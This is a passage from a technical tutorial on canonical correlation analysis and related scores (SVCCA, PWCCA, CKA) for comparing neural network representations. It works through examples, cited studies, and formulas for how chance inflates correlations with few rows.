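$$R^2_{E \text{ from } H} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i^2\,\lVert\Sigma_{EE}\mathbf{b}_i\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{EE}}$$

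where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries, here the total variance of E. The squared length of each pattern is the amount of E's variance along that variate.

Rescaling the units can widen the gap or change its sign. If the first unit is $0.01a$ instead of $10a$, the R² for H from E falls from 0.64 to 0.50, while the R² for E from H stays at 0.59. A regression can undo any change in the scale of its predictors, but the scale of each target determines how much it counts toward the R². To find out what a hidden state encodes, we need the R² for E from H, which the canonical correlations alone don't determine.

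### When one matrix is wider

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* compares a maze agent's hidden states (H) with images of its path (E). It gives 4,000 samples of 128 neural features and 4,000 images of 441 pixels as typical sizes. The number of pairs cannot exceed the number of columns in the narrower matrix, so at most 128 correlations are above zero. If the pixels are not redundant, E has 441 variates, and at least 313 of them have an R² of 0 when predicted linearly from H.

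No linear map from 128 units can recover all of an arbitrary 441-dimensional embedding. Even if all 128 correlations were 1, the average R² over E's variates would be 128/441, or 0.29. In the other direction, the 441 pixels would recover all 128 units perfectly.

The pooled R² for E could still be close to 1, because it weights each direction by its variance. Neighbouring pixels in a picture of a path tend to be correlated, so a few dozen combinations of pixels might account for most of the variance. Whether 128 units are enough for a high pooled R² depends on the embedding's variance in each direction as well as its width.

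The paper's workflow applies principal component analysis (PCA) to both sides before CCA. PCA rotates the data onto uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance. If we keep all the directions, the canonical correlations don't change. If we drop some, the correlations describe only the part of the image that we kept, and an R² calculated from them omits the dropped variance from its denominator.

*Embodied World Models* proposes that if the agent has encoded spatial properties such as direction and distance, the first several correlations should be high, for example above 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 gives an R² of 0.64, but for a combination of pixels that CCA chose because it was predictable. Direction and distance may lie mostly along other combinations, or may not be weighted sums of pixels at all. Using regression to predict direction and distance would be a more direct test.

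### Reading pairs against known attributes

The variates are easier to interpret when the columns of E have names. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, compared several kinds of embedding with tables of yes/no attributes:

| Rows | Attributes | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 2,458 sentences | 47 concepts, such as location or genre | Sentence embeddings from two models |
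| 6,040 film viewers | 9 columns for gender, age and occupation | 50 dimensions learned from film ratings |
| 15,342 words | 81 suffixes, such as *-ness* or *-ly* | 300-dimensional word embeddings |

They calculated the correlations on all the rows. For a null baseline, they shuffled the rows of the attribute table 50 or 100 times and recalculated the correlations each time. The real correlations were always higher than the shuffled ones. For the viewers, the first few real correlations were about three times as high as the shuffled ones, and they were about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the training data as after 5.

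Each variate on the attribute side is a weighted sum of the yes/no columns. To interpret it, we can correlate each attribute with it, which gives the structure correlations from the previous section. These also show how well each attribute can be decoded. Suppose, for instance, that the column "female" correlates at 0.8 with a variate whose canonical correlation is 0.6, and at 0.6 with another whose canonical correlation is 0.3. Its squared structure correlations, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to 1, so these two variates account for the whole column. Its R² is then

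$$0.64 \times 0.36 + 0.36 \times 0.09 = 0.26$$

When least-squares regression predicts a yes/no attribute, R² equals the difference between the average prediction for viewers who have the attribute and the average for those who don't. Here, the average prediction would be 0.26 higher for women.

Guo and colleagues report correlations for pairs of variates, not an R² for each attribute. Their results show that some combinations of attributes are present in the embeddings, but we would need the structure correlations to know which attributes make up those combinations.

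In a second test, they predicted embeddings from attributes, the opposite of decoding. They predicted the embedding of each of 278 words from 45 columns marking roots and suffixes, after fitting on the other words. The cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings, which would be 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.44. They conclude that the roots and suffixes fail to capture a fair amount of information. That is unsurprising, because predictions from 45 columns can span at most 45 of the 300 dimensions, however well the embeddings encode the suffixes. The same test gave 0.97 for film viewers, but they first averaged those embeddings within 14 groups defined by gender and age, which removes most of the differences between individuals.

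### The average over many targets

A researcher with no particular target in mind can use the average agreement between readouts, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams analysed. For CCA, this average reduces to the mean of the squared canonical correlations.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two matrices with $n$ matching rows and centred columns, such as the hidden states of two networks. A target $z$ assigns one number to each row. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights $\mathbf{w}$ of a readout from $X$ by maximising

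$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top X\mathbf{w} - \frac{1}{2}\mathbf{w}^\top G(X)\,\mathbf{w}$$

The first term is large when the readout $X\mathbf{w}$ varies with the target. The second is a penalty, and they mostly consider penalties of the form $G(X) = \alpha C_X + \beta I$, where $C_X = X^\top X/n$ is the covariance matrix. The constant $\alpha$ penalises the activity of the readout, which they compare to a limit on a neuron's energy use. The constant $\beta$ penalises large weights, which they compare to the cost of building and maintaining strong synapses. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights:

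$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{1}{n}G(X)^{-1}X^\top z$$

Choosing $G(X) = C_X$ gives CCA, and the weights $\mathbf{w}^*$ are then those of ordinary least squares. Choosing $G(X) = C_X + \lambda I$ gives ridge regression, and choosing a multiple of the identity leads to CKA.

If $\mathbf{y}^*$ contains the best weights for reading the same target from $Y$, the agreement between the two readouts is their inner product, $\langle X\mathbf{w}^*, Y\mathbf{y}^*\rangle$. With the CCA penalty, each readout is the projection of $z$ onto the subspace spanned by the columns of its matrix. This projection is the point in the subspace closest to $z$. Writing $P_X$ and $P_Y$ for the two projections, we get

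$$\langle X\mathbf{w}^*, Y\mathbf{y}^*\rangle = z^\top P_X P_Y z$$

Now suppose we draw $z$ at random, so that its entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The average of this expression is $\operatorname{tr}(P_X P_Y)$. With the perpendicular columns $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ from the QR decomposition, $P_X = Q_X Q_X^\top$ and $P_Y = Q_Y Q_Y^\top$. The trace is therefore the sum of the squared entries of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, $\sum_i\rho_i^2$. Comparing a matrix of $N$ independent columns with itself gives $N$. For two matrices of this width, dividing by that maximum gives

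$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\langle X\mathbf{w}^*, Y\mathbf{y}^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\langle X\mathbf{w}^*, X\mathbf{w}^*\rangle\;\mathbb{E}\langle Y\mathbf{y}^*, Y\mathbf{y}^*\rangle}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over targets. In the two-signal example, the result is (0.64 + 0.5)/2 = 0.57.

Harvey and colleagues state this for matrices of equal width. If the widths are $p$ and $q$, the same steps give $\sum_i\rho_i^2/\sqrt{pq}$. With 128 units, 441 pixels and all 128 correlations equal to 1, this is 0.54, the geometric mean of the average R² for predicting H's variates (1) and the average R² for predicting E's (0.29).

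They also define a best case and a worst case, which are the largest and smallest agreement over all targets of length 1. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(P_XP_Y + P_YP_X)$. For CCA, they can be worked out from the spectrum:

$$\text{best} = \frac{\rho_1(1+\rho_1)}{2}, \qquad \text{worst} = \min_i\left(-\frac{\rho_i(1-\rho_i)}{2}\right)$$

Agreement depends strongly on the target. It is highest for the target halfway between the two variates of the first pair, where it reaches 0.72 in the two-signal example. The worst target in that example, with an agreement of −0.10, is the difference between the variates of the second pair, $b$ and $(b+\varepsilon)/\sqrt{2}$. This difference consists mostly of the noise $\varepsilon$. Its best readouts from H and from E correlate at −0.71, even though the two variates correlate at +0.71, but both readouts are poor, with an R²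 of only 0.15 each.

### Do these targets resemble real tasks?

The theorem's target values are uncorrelated across rows, so two nearly identical inputs can have unrelated targets. In most real tasks, similar inputs have similar targets, and consecutive steps of a sequence often do too. With 4,000 rows and 128 columns, a linear readout captures only 3.2% of the variance of the theorem's targets on average. The score is still meaningful because the normalisation removes the part that neither readout can capture, but the score measures how well the readouts agree, not how accurate they are.

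Harvey and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and outline a way to relax it by making target values correlate more strongly for closer inputs. For example, the values for inputs $x$ and $x'$ could have covariance $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\gamma)$. A large $\gamma$ gives smooth tasks, and shrinking $\gamma$ towards zero brings back the uncorrelated targets. If $K_z$ is the matrix of these covariances, the average agreement becomes $\operatorname{tr}(P_X K_z P_Y)$, which generally depends on more than the canonical correlations. This approach requires deciding which inputs count as close.

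The mean also gives every variate the same weight, whether or not the task depends on it. Suppose two networks have 100 canonical correlations, of which 99 are 1 and the last is 0. The mean squared correlation is 0.99, but if the task depends only on the last variate of each network, neither network's task-relevant variate can be linearly decoded from the other network.

Conversely, two classifiers can give nearly the same outputs from linearly unrelated representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed such pairs in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Each classifier represents an input as a point in a low-dimensional space and has one vector per class. The probability of a class increases with the inner product between its vector and the point. The second classifier has the same vectors as the first but assigns them to different classes,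 and each class's cluster of points moves with its vector. Both classifiers therefore favour the same class for every input, but the clusters have different neighbours in the second representation.

Lengthening the class vectors makes both classifiers more confident without moving any points. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. The classifiers can therefore produce almost identical outputs even though a linear map from one representation to the other recovers almost nothing.

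Nielsen and colleagues' evidence from trained networks is weaker. Two image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, and some of their clusters had swapped places. But the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the classifiers made different predictions even though they performed equally well. The representations were also restricted to two dimensions, which forces ten classes into a small space where their arrangement matters a great deal. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

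These cases suggest using the mean when we have no task in mind. When we know the task, it is better to apply the rule for arbitrary targets or fit a readout for that task. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* cites another reason for caution: in experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025), where researchers knew which model had generated the data, a different model frequently had the best linear-readout score.

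### From correlations to information

If H and E are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their columns follows a normal distribution, the canonical correlations determine the mutual information between them:

$$I(H;E) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1-\rho_i^2)$$

To derive this, we first replace the columns with the variates, which doesn't change the mutual information because the map is invertible. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so the pairs are independent of one another and their information adds up, as *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors* (2021) sets out. For a single pair, knowing $u_i$ reduces the variance of $v_i$ from 1 to $1-\rho_i^2$. The entropy of a Gaussian variable, a measure of its uncertainty, is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the entropy of $v_i$ falls by $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2)$.

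If the signals and noise in the two-signal example are Gaussian, the result is

$$-\tfrac12(\log 0.36 + \log 0.5) = 0.857 \text{ nats}$$

or 1.24 bits. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

*Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (2019) gives an inequality that relates the Gaussian information to R². Half the sum of the squared correlations is never more than the information. In the example, half the sum is 0.57. The two quantities are close when the correlations are small, but they diverge as a correlation approaches 1. Raising a correlation from 0.99 to 0.999 increases R² only from 0.980 to 0.998, but it adds 1.15 nats to the information. A small error in estimating a high correlation can therefore cause a large error in the information.

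Neural network activations are generally not Gaussian. For instance, the entries of a GRU's hidden state normally lie between −1 and 1, whereas a Gaussian variable is unbounded. On such data, the formula's result can be too high or too low.

The formula underestimates the information when the relation is nonlinear. The unit from the first section that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, so the formula gives zero, even though the unit fully determines its square and so carries 0.64 nats of information about it. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses canonical correlations to estimate information, describes a case in which the correlation stays at zero while the true information grows without limit.

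The formula can also overestimate mutual information. Two yes/no variables that are each "yes" half the time and match in 95% of rows have a correlation of 0.9. The formula then gives 0.83 nats, but the true mutual information is 0.49 nats, and a yes/no variable can carry at most 0.69 nats. The squared correlation of 0.81 is still the correct R² for predicting one variable from the other, because this equality doesn't require Gaussian data.

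## Which single number should summarise many correlations?

Researchers usually compare more than one pair of matrices. Morcos and colleagues, for example, trained 200 image classifiers with different learning rates and random starting weights, then compared the same layer in every pair of networks. This produced 19,900 canonical spectra, too many to read one by one, so they reduced each spectrum to one number. Based on these numbers, the networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates. Choosing how to compute the number requires deciding how much each direction of a representation should count.

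### Averaging the correlations or their squares

The simplest score, which Raghu and colleagues used, is the mean canonical correlation:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(p,q)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

The alternative is to average $\rho_i^2$, which can rank comparisons differently. The spectra (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a mean of 0.5, but their mean squares are 0.5 and 0.25. For decoding, the mean square is easier to interpret because each $\rho_i^2$ is an R². In the plain mean, a correlation of 0.1 counts a tenth as much as a perfect one, although it explains only 1% of its variate's variance. Many weak correlations can therefore add up to a moderate mean.

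Papers also differ in what they divide by. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) defines CCA similarity as the undivided sum of the squared correlations, so a value of 40 is high for two 50-unit layers but low for two 400-unit layers. Dividing by the narrower width, as in the formula above, gives an average over the narrower matrix's variates. That average can be 1 even if most of the wider matrix's variates are unpredictable.

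Since CCA ignores variance, both means count faint directions as much as strong ones. SVCCA and PWCCA are two attempts to correct this.

### SVCCA: drop the faint directions first

SVCCA, which stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, has two steps:

1. Apply the SVD to each centred matrix and keep the leading directions, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Apply CCA to the reduced matrices and average the correlations.

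The first step of SVCCA removes low-variance directions, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the reason for this step with three imaginary layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful content in C. CCA gives the same 50 perfect correlations whether A is compared with B or with C. If the noise is faint, the first step of SVCCA cuts B to 50 dimensions but leaves C at 200.

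However, the SVCCA score is still 1 in both cases, because the formula divides by the smaller width. Only the number of retained directions distinguishes B from C, so it is worth reporting alongside the score. The first step matters more when we compare B directly with C, where it raises the mean from 0.25 to 1 if B's noise is unrelated to C.

The threshold can also remove a signal that a linear probe would find. In the two-signal example, where $H = (10a,\; b+\varepsilon)$ and $E = (a+\delta,\; b)$, the first unit accounts for 98.0% of H's variance, so a 99% threshold keeps both units and the score is (0.8 + 0.707)/2 = 0.754. If the first unit were $20a$, it would account for 99.5%, and SVCCA would drop the second unit. The score would rise to 0.8, even though the comparison would no longer include $b$ and H would be no better at predicting E.

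The meaning of "99%" also depends on what is summed. The rule in the SVCCA paper's appendix adds up the singular values, whereas variance is proportional to their squares. Under that rule, the unit $20a$ makes up only 93% of the total, so $b$ is kept.

SVCCA is not invariant to every invertible linear map, because its threshold depends on variance. Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation slightly lowered the SVCCA similarity between neighbouring layers in their networks. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each feature, which would leave ordinary CCA unchanged, but it lowered SVCCA similarity because it changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

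### PWCCA: weight each correlation

Morcos and colleagues looked for direct evidence that some directions matter less than others. They compared a layer at many points in training with the same layer at the end, in an image classifier and recurrent language models. Many of the correlations were still changing well after performance levelled off.

Morcos and colleagues then used CCA to compare the layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and picked out the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions. The well-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others soon lost their correlation with the layer. The researchers concluded that the unstable directions are probably noise that the network does not need. This is a reasonable inference, but the experiment did not test whether removing those directions hurts performance.

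Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|$$

In this formula, $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical variate of the first matrix, scaled to length 1 (not a hidden state), and $z_j$ is the column of that matrix containing the $j$-th unit's activations. Each inner product is proportional to the covariance between a unit and the variate, so the weight $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the sum of the absolute entries of the variate's pattern, $\Sigma_{HH}\mathbf{a}_i$.

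In the two-signal example, the patterns in H are (10, 0) and (0, 1.414), so the weighted mean is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.8 + 1.414 \times 0.707}{11.414} = 0.788$$

If E comes first, the patterns are (1.25, 0) and (0, 1), and the result is 0.759. The correlations are the same in either order, but the weights come from only one matrix, so the score is not symmetric. To find out what a hidden state encodes about E, we should take the weights from E. Weights from H measure how much of H's own activity the shared directions make up.

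Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that squaring both the inner products and the correlations in PWCCA gives the pooled R² for predicting the first matrix from the second, as long as the first is no wider than the second. In the example, this gives 0.64 with weights from H and 0.59 with weights from E, the same values that regression gave in the previous section.

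The pooled R², which uses squared values, has the further advantage that rotating the units doesn't change it. Rotation can change PWCCA because PWCCA uses absolute values, which give a variate spread evenly over 100 units ten times the weight of a variate with the same total variance in a single unit. For questions about decoding, the pooled R² seems the better weighted summary.

#### The toy test

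Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on two artificial networks, each with 200 units and 2,000 data points. In the first network, they filled $k$ units with random signals, where $k$ ranged from 20 to 199, and the remaining units with noise of smaller amplitude. For the second, they applied a random rotation to the same signals and drew fresh noise. The two networks therefore contained the same signals in different linear combinations.

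With $k$ = 20, the signals contribute 20 perfect correlations out of 200. If the noise units had no chance correlations, the plain mean would be 0.1, even though the networks share all their signal. Morcos and colleagues found that the plain mean fell sharply as the proportion of noise units grew, while PWCCA stayed fairly steady and SVCCA was in between.

The design favours weighting because the signal always had more variance than the noise. Morcos and colleagues justify this on the grounds that removing small weights from trained networks usually does little harm. If a network represented something important weakly, alongside strong but irrelevant activity, weighting would hide it.

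The choice of score also affected one of their findings about real networks. They trained some classifiers on correct labels and others on random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Measured with PWCCA, the networks trained on correct labels became more similar to one another in the last two layers. The unweighted mean gave the same broad pattern but without this increase.

### The case against full linear invariance

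The argument for CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps is that a network can undo any such map. If we multiply a layer's activations by $M$ and the next layer's weights by $M^{-1}$, the output stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but argue that a similarity score should be invariant only to rotations and overall scale.

They object on practical grounds that every score with CCA's invariance gives the same value, whatever the layer represents, once the layer has at least as many units as there are examples. They also argue that training depends on scale. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the most variance, so two representations that differ by a linear map can lead to different learning. Finally, they find that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. CCA gives the same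 score to two networks that match only in those directions as to two that match only in the directions with the least variance.

They propose CKA instead. Its linear version starts from the dot products between examples. $HH^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of hidden states, and $EE^\top$ does the same for the embeddings. Reading each of these $n \times n$ matrices as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the lists. For centred data, it equals

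$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert E^\top H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^\top H\rVert_F\,\lVert E^\top E\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert\Sigma_{HE}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Sigma_{HH}\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma_{EE}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

To compare this with CCA, let $s_i$ and $t_j$ be the principal components of H and E, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variances along them. Then

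$$\text{mean } \rho^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\langle s_i,t_j\rangle^2}{\min(p,q)}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle s_i,t_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Both scores add up the same squared overlaps, but CKA first multiplies each one by the variances of the two components. If every component has the same variance and the matrices have the same number of columns, the scores are identical.

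#### Matching layers across retrained networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on a task with a known answer. They trained ten convolutional image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each score to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. They repeated the test with ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using the representations of 75,804 tokens. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each score identified the right layer. The two transformer columns refer to different points within each layer.

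| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers, after attention or feed-forward step | Transformers, after adding the layer's input back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ρ | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean ρ² | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean ρ) | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression R² | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

The convolutional networks had nine layers to choose from, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Linear CKA was almost perfect, but the CCA scores did no better than guessing, and the mean ρ did much worse. Changing the SVCCA threshold did not help.

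People usually cite the result in the first column, but for the transformers, the mean ρ² did better than linear CKA at both points shown. One likely reason is that the transformer layers all had the same width and there were many tokens, whereas the convolutional layers varied in width, and extra width raises canonical correlations by chance. Recurrent networks are more like the transformers in this respect, because the hidden state has the same width at every step and a long text provides many rows, although neighbouring rows are far from independent.

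CCA also misses some information in the transformers. One operation in each layer multiplies every feature by its own learned constant. This doesn't change CCA scores, and the mean ρ² picked the right layer 87.8% of the time both before and after the operation. The accuracy of linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, so the learned constants contain information about which layer is which.

Matching layers tests whether a score can tell layers apart, not whether it measures decodability. If two neighbouring layers linearly encode the same content, a good measure of decodability should rate them as equally similar to a third layer, even though it would then fail to pick out the right match.

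### What CKA misses

In the two-signal example, the sum of squares of $\Sigma_{HE}$ is 10² + 1² = 101, so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{101}{\sqrt{100^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{1.5625^2+1^2}} = 0.544$$

Of the 101 in the numerator, 100 comes from $a$ and only 1 from $b$. To see the effect, we can replace one of the signals in H with noise of the same variance:

| Signal replaced in H | R² for $b$ | Mean ρ² | PWCCA, weights from H | CKA |
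|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.788 | 0.544 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.32 | 0.701 | 0.539 |
| $a$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.005 |

Removing $b$ lowers CKA by only 0.005, although the R² of a probe for $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0. Removing $a$ instead brings CKA almost to zero, but $b$ is as decodable as before. PWCCA with weights from H behaves similarly, though less extremely.

This follows because CKA penalises large weights, which stops a readout from amplifying a low-variance direction. Each direction of H enters the readout in proportion to its variance, so in this example the first unit has 50 times as much influence as the second. Harvey and Lipshutz describe a family of scores that goes smoothly from CCA to CKA as the penalty changes.

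CKA is a reasonable choice for testing whether two networks organise their strongest activity in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues found that about 10 of the 64 dimensions in the last hidden layer of their image classifiers were shared, roughly one for each of the ten classes. But neither a high nor a low CKA shows whether a hidden state linearly encodes a particular variable.

### How much the scores disagree in practice

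Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, grouped 35 vision models into families by architecture and training method. They tested how well each similarity score distinguishes same-family pairs from different-family pairs. They measured this with d′, the difference between the average similarities of the two kinds of pair, divided by the typical spread within each kind.

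Linear CKA had a d′ of 3.91, compared with 2.09 for an R²-like measure of how well one model's units predict another's, 1.55 for PWCCA and 1.02 for SVCCA. SVCCA and PWCCA agreed closely with each other but less with the other measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that the CCA measures may have a low d′ because linearly accessible information is more similar across model families than geometry is, although they leave open whether the methods themselves are at fault.

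Their PWCCA figure may be close to a plain mean of the canonical correlations. Their printed formula computes each weight from the total absolute value of the variate itself, not from its inner products with the units. Variates with variance 1 all have similar totals, so the weights are nearly equal if the code follows the formula.

CKA and SVCCA can also share a bias. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that more capable models converge towards a shared representation, and raw similarity scores tend to rise with capability. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, describe work by Gröger and colleagues, who recalculated the scores after shuffling how examples were paired between models and used the results to correct the original scores. After the correction, the upward trends in both CKA and SVCCA largely disappeared, but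 the trends remained in measures of whether two models give an example the same nearest neighbours. Agreement between CKA and a CCA score is therefore weak confirmation if the same bias could have raised both.

#### Summing transformed correlations

A recent variant gives extra credit to very high correlations. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, compare attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens. They follow the first step of SVCCA but then add up the Fisher transforms of the correlations instead of averaging them:

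$$S = \sum_i \operatorname{atanh}(\rho_i) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\frac{1+\rho_i}{1-\rho_i}$$

They link the highest-scoring pairs of heads into a graph and report that models whose graphs have more tightly connected clusters and short paths do better on a reasoning benchmark.

Huang and colleagues chose the $\operatorname{atanh}$ transform to emphasise strongly correlated directions. A pair of variates with a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.55 to the score, while a pair with a correlation of 0.99 adds 2.65. But many weak correlations can still dominate the sum, because $\operatorname{atanh}(\rho)$ is nearly equal to $\rho$ when $\rho$ is small. For example, 100 correlations of 0.1 add 10.0. In the Gaussian formula for mutual information, those 100 would add only 0.50, compared with 1.96 for the single correlation of 0.99. The sum also tends to grow with the number of directions that the first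 step retains.

The transform is infinite at $\rho$ = 1, so the method caps each correlation slightly below 1. A cap of 0.999 maps a perfect correlation to 3.8, and a cap of 0.999999 maps it to 7.3. The choice of cap can therefore change which pairs of heads rank highest.

### Print the spectrum

The safest practice is to report the whole canonical spectrum, at least for the main comparisons. Suppose two 512-unit layers have 25 correlations of 0.95 and 487 of 0.1. Their mean ρ² of 0.05 suggests almost no relation, even though 25 directions can be decoded with an R² of 0.9. If all 512 correlations were 0.23, the mean ρ² would be the same, but no direction could be decoded with an R² above about 0.05. A plot of $\rho_i^2$ against $i$ distinguishes the two cases.

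The spectrum also lets readers calculate whichever mean they prefer. If the plot shows how much of E's variance lies along each variate, they can calculate the pooled R² for predicting E. They can't calculate CKA, which depends on the variances along the principal components and has to be reported separately. Plotting held-out canonical correlations and a null baseline on the same axes would show how much of the curve is due to chance.

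When there are too many comparisons for that, the score should match the question. For a known target, the score should be the held-out R² of a probe. For a whole embedding, it should be the pooled R² for predicting E from H if the embedding's scale is meaningful, and the sum of the squared correlations divided by E's width if the scale is arbitrary. Any weighted or truncated score should be reported with its settings, including the variance threshold, the number of directions kept and the matrix that supplied the weights.

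## When does a high correlation come from too little data?

CCA sets its weights to maximize the correlation on the rows it analyses, so it also fits accidental patterns in those rows. These patterns produce higher correlations when there are more columns and fewer rows. With enough columns relative to rows, even two matrices of random numbers correlate perfectly.

### Perfect correlations between unrelated matrices

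Centring makes the $n$ entries of every column add up to zero, which leaves all the columns in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. If no columns are redundant, H's columns span $p$ of these dimensions and E's span $q$. When $p+q$ exceeds $n-1$, the two subspaces must share at least

$$p + q - (n-1)$$

dimensions. Any direction they share is both a weighted sum of H's columns and a weighted sum of E's, so its canonical correlation is exactly 1. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give the same count for uncentred data, with $n$ in place of $n-1$. The open book from earlier is a small case: 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the shared dimension is the spine.

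The maze example had 128 hidden units and 441 pixels. With 500 rows, at least (128 + 441) − (500 − 1) = 70 of the 128 correlations equal 1, even if both matrices contain only random numbers. With 442 rows, all 128 do. On new rows of random numbers, the same weighted sums would have correlations close to zero.

### The highest correlation to expect by chance

With 570 or more rows, no correlation has to be 1, but chance still produces high ones. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated two independent matrices of random numbers, each with 500 rows, one with 100 columns and the other with 150. The true correlations were all zero, but the squared sample correlations formed a broad hump that matched a known curve, the Wachter distribution. For matrices of these sizes, the curve runs from 0.01 to 0.75.

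The upper end of the curve tells us how high chance can reach. Let $\alpha = p/n$ and $\beta = q/n$, with $\alpha+\beta$ below 1. If the matrices grow while these ratios stay fixed, the largest correlation between independent matrices approaches

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\alpha(1-\beta)} + \sqrt{\beta(1-\alpha)}$$

and the smallest approaches the difference between the two square roots. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) credits the first result of this kind to Wachter (1980) and uses a version that doesn't require Gaussian data. For 128 units and 441 pixels, $\rho_{\max}$ is 0.89 with 1,000 rows and 0.32 with 10,000.

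If H is the narrower matrix, the mean squared correlation expected by chance is $q/(n-1)$, or 0.44 with 1,000 rows in the maze example. To derive this, note that the sum of the squared correlations is $\operatorname{tr}(P_H P_E)$, where $P_H$ and $P_E$ are the projections onto the two subspaces. Projecting a vector onto a random $p$-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a share $p/(n-1)$ of its squared length. The expected total for $q$ perpendicular unit vectors is therefore $pq/(n-1)$, and dividing by the $p$ correlations gives the mean.

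These formulas closely predict the correlations between randomly paired prompts and responses in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment. With 25 directions on each side and 200 pairs, the expected mean squared correlation is 25/199 ≈ 0.13, which matches what they found. The limit for the largest correlation is 0.66, and they found 0.64. In small matrices the largest correlation usually falls slightly below the limit, and the finite-size correction in Bykhovskaya and Gorin's review lowers the prediction to 0.64.

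### What chance does to a real relation

Suppose that one pair of variates has a true correlation $\rho$ and all the other true correlations are zero. For Gaussian data, Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the value that the largest sample correlation $\hat\rho$ approaches. Written with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it is

$$\hat\rho^2 = \frac{\big[\rho^2+\alpha(1-\rho^2)\big]\big[\rho^2+\beta(1-\rho^2)\big]}{\rho^2} \qquad\text{if}\qquad \rho^2 > \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}}$$

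If $\rho^2$ is below this threshold, the largest sample correlation $\hat\rho$ approaches $\rho_{\max}$, exactly as it would if H and E were unrelated, so it can't be used to detect the relation. Above the threshold, $\hat\rho$ is always higher than $\rho$.

For 128 units and 441 pixels, the formulas give:

| Independent rows | Range of chance correlations | Weakest true correlation that stands out | Estimate when the true correlation is 0.7 |
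|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 to 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 0.16 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

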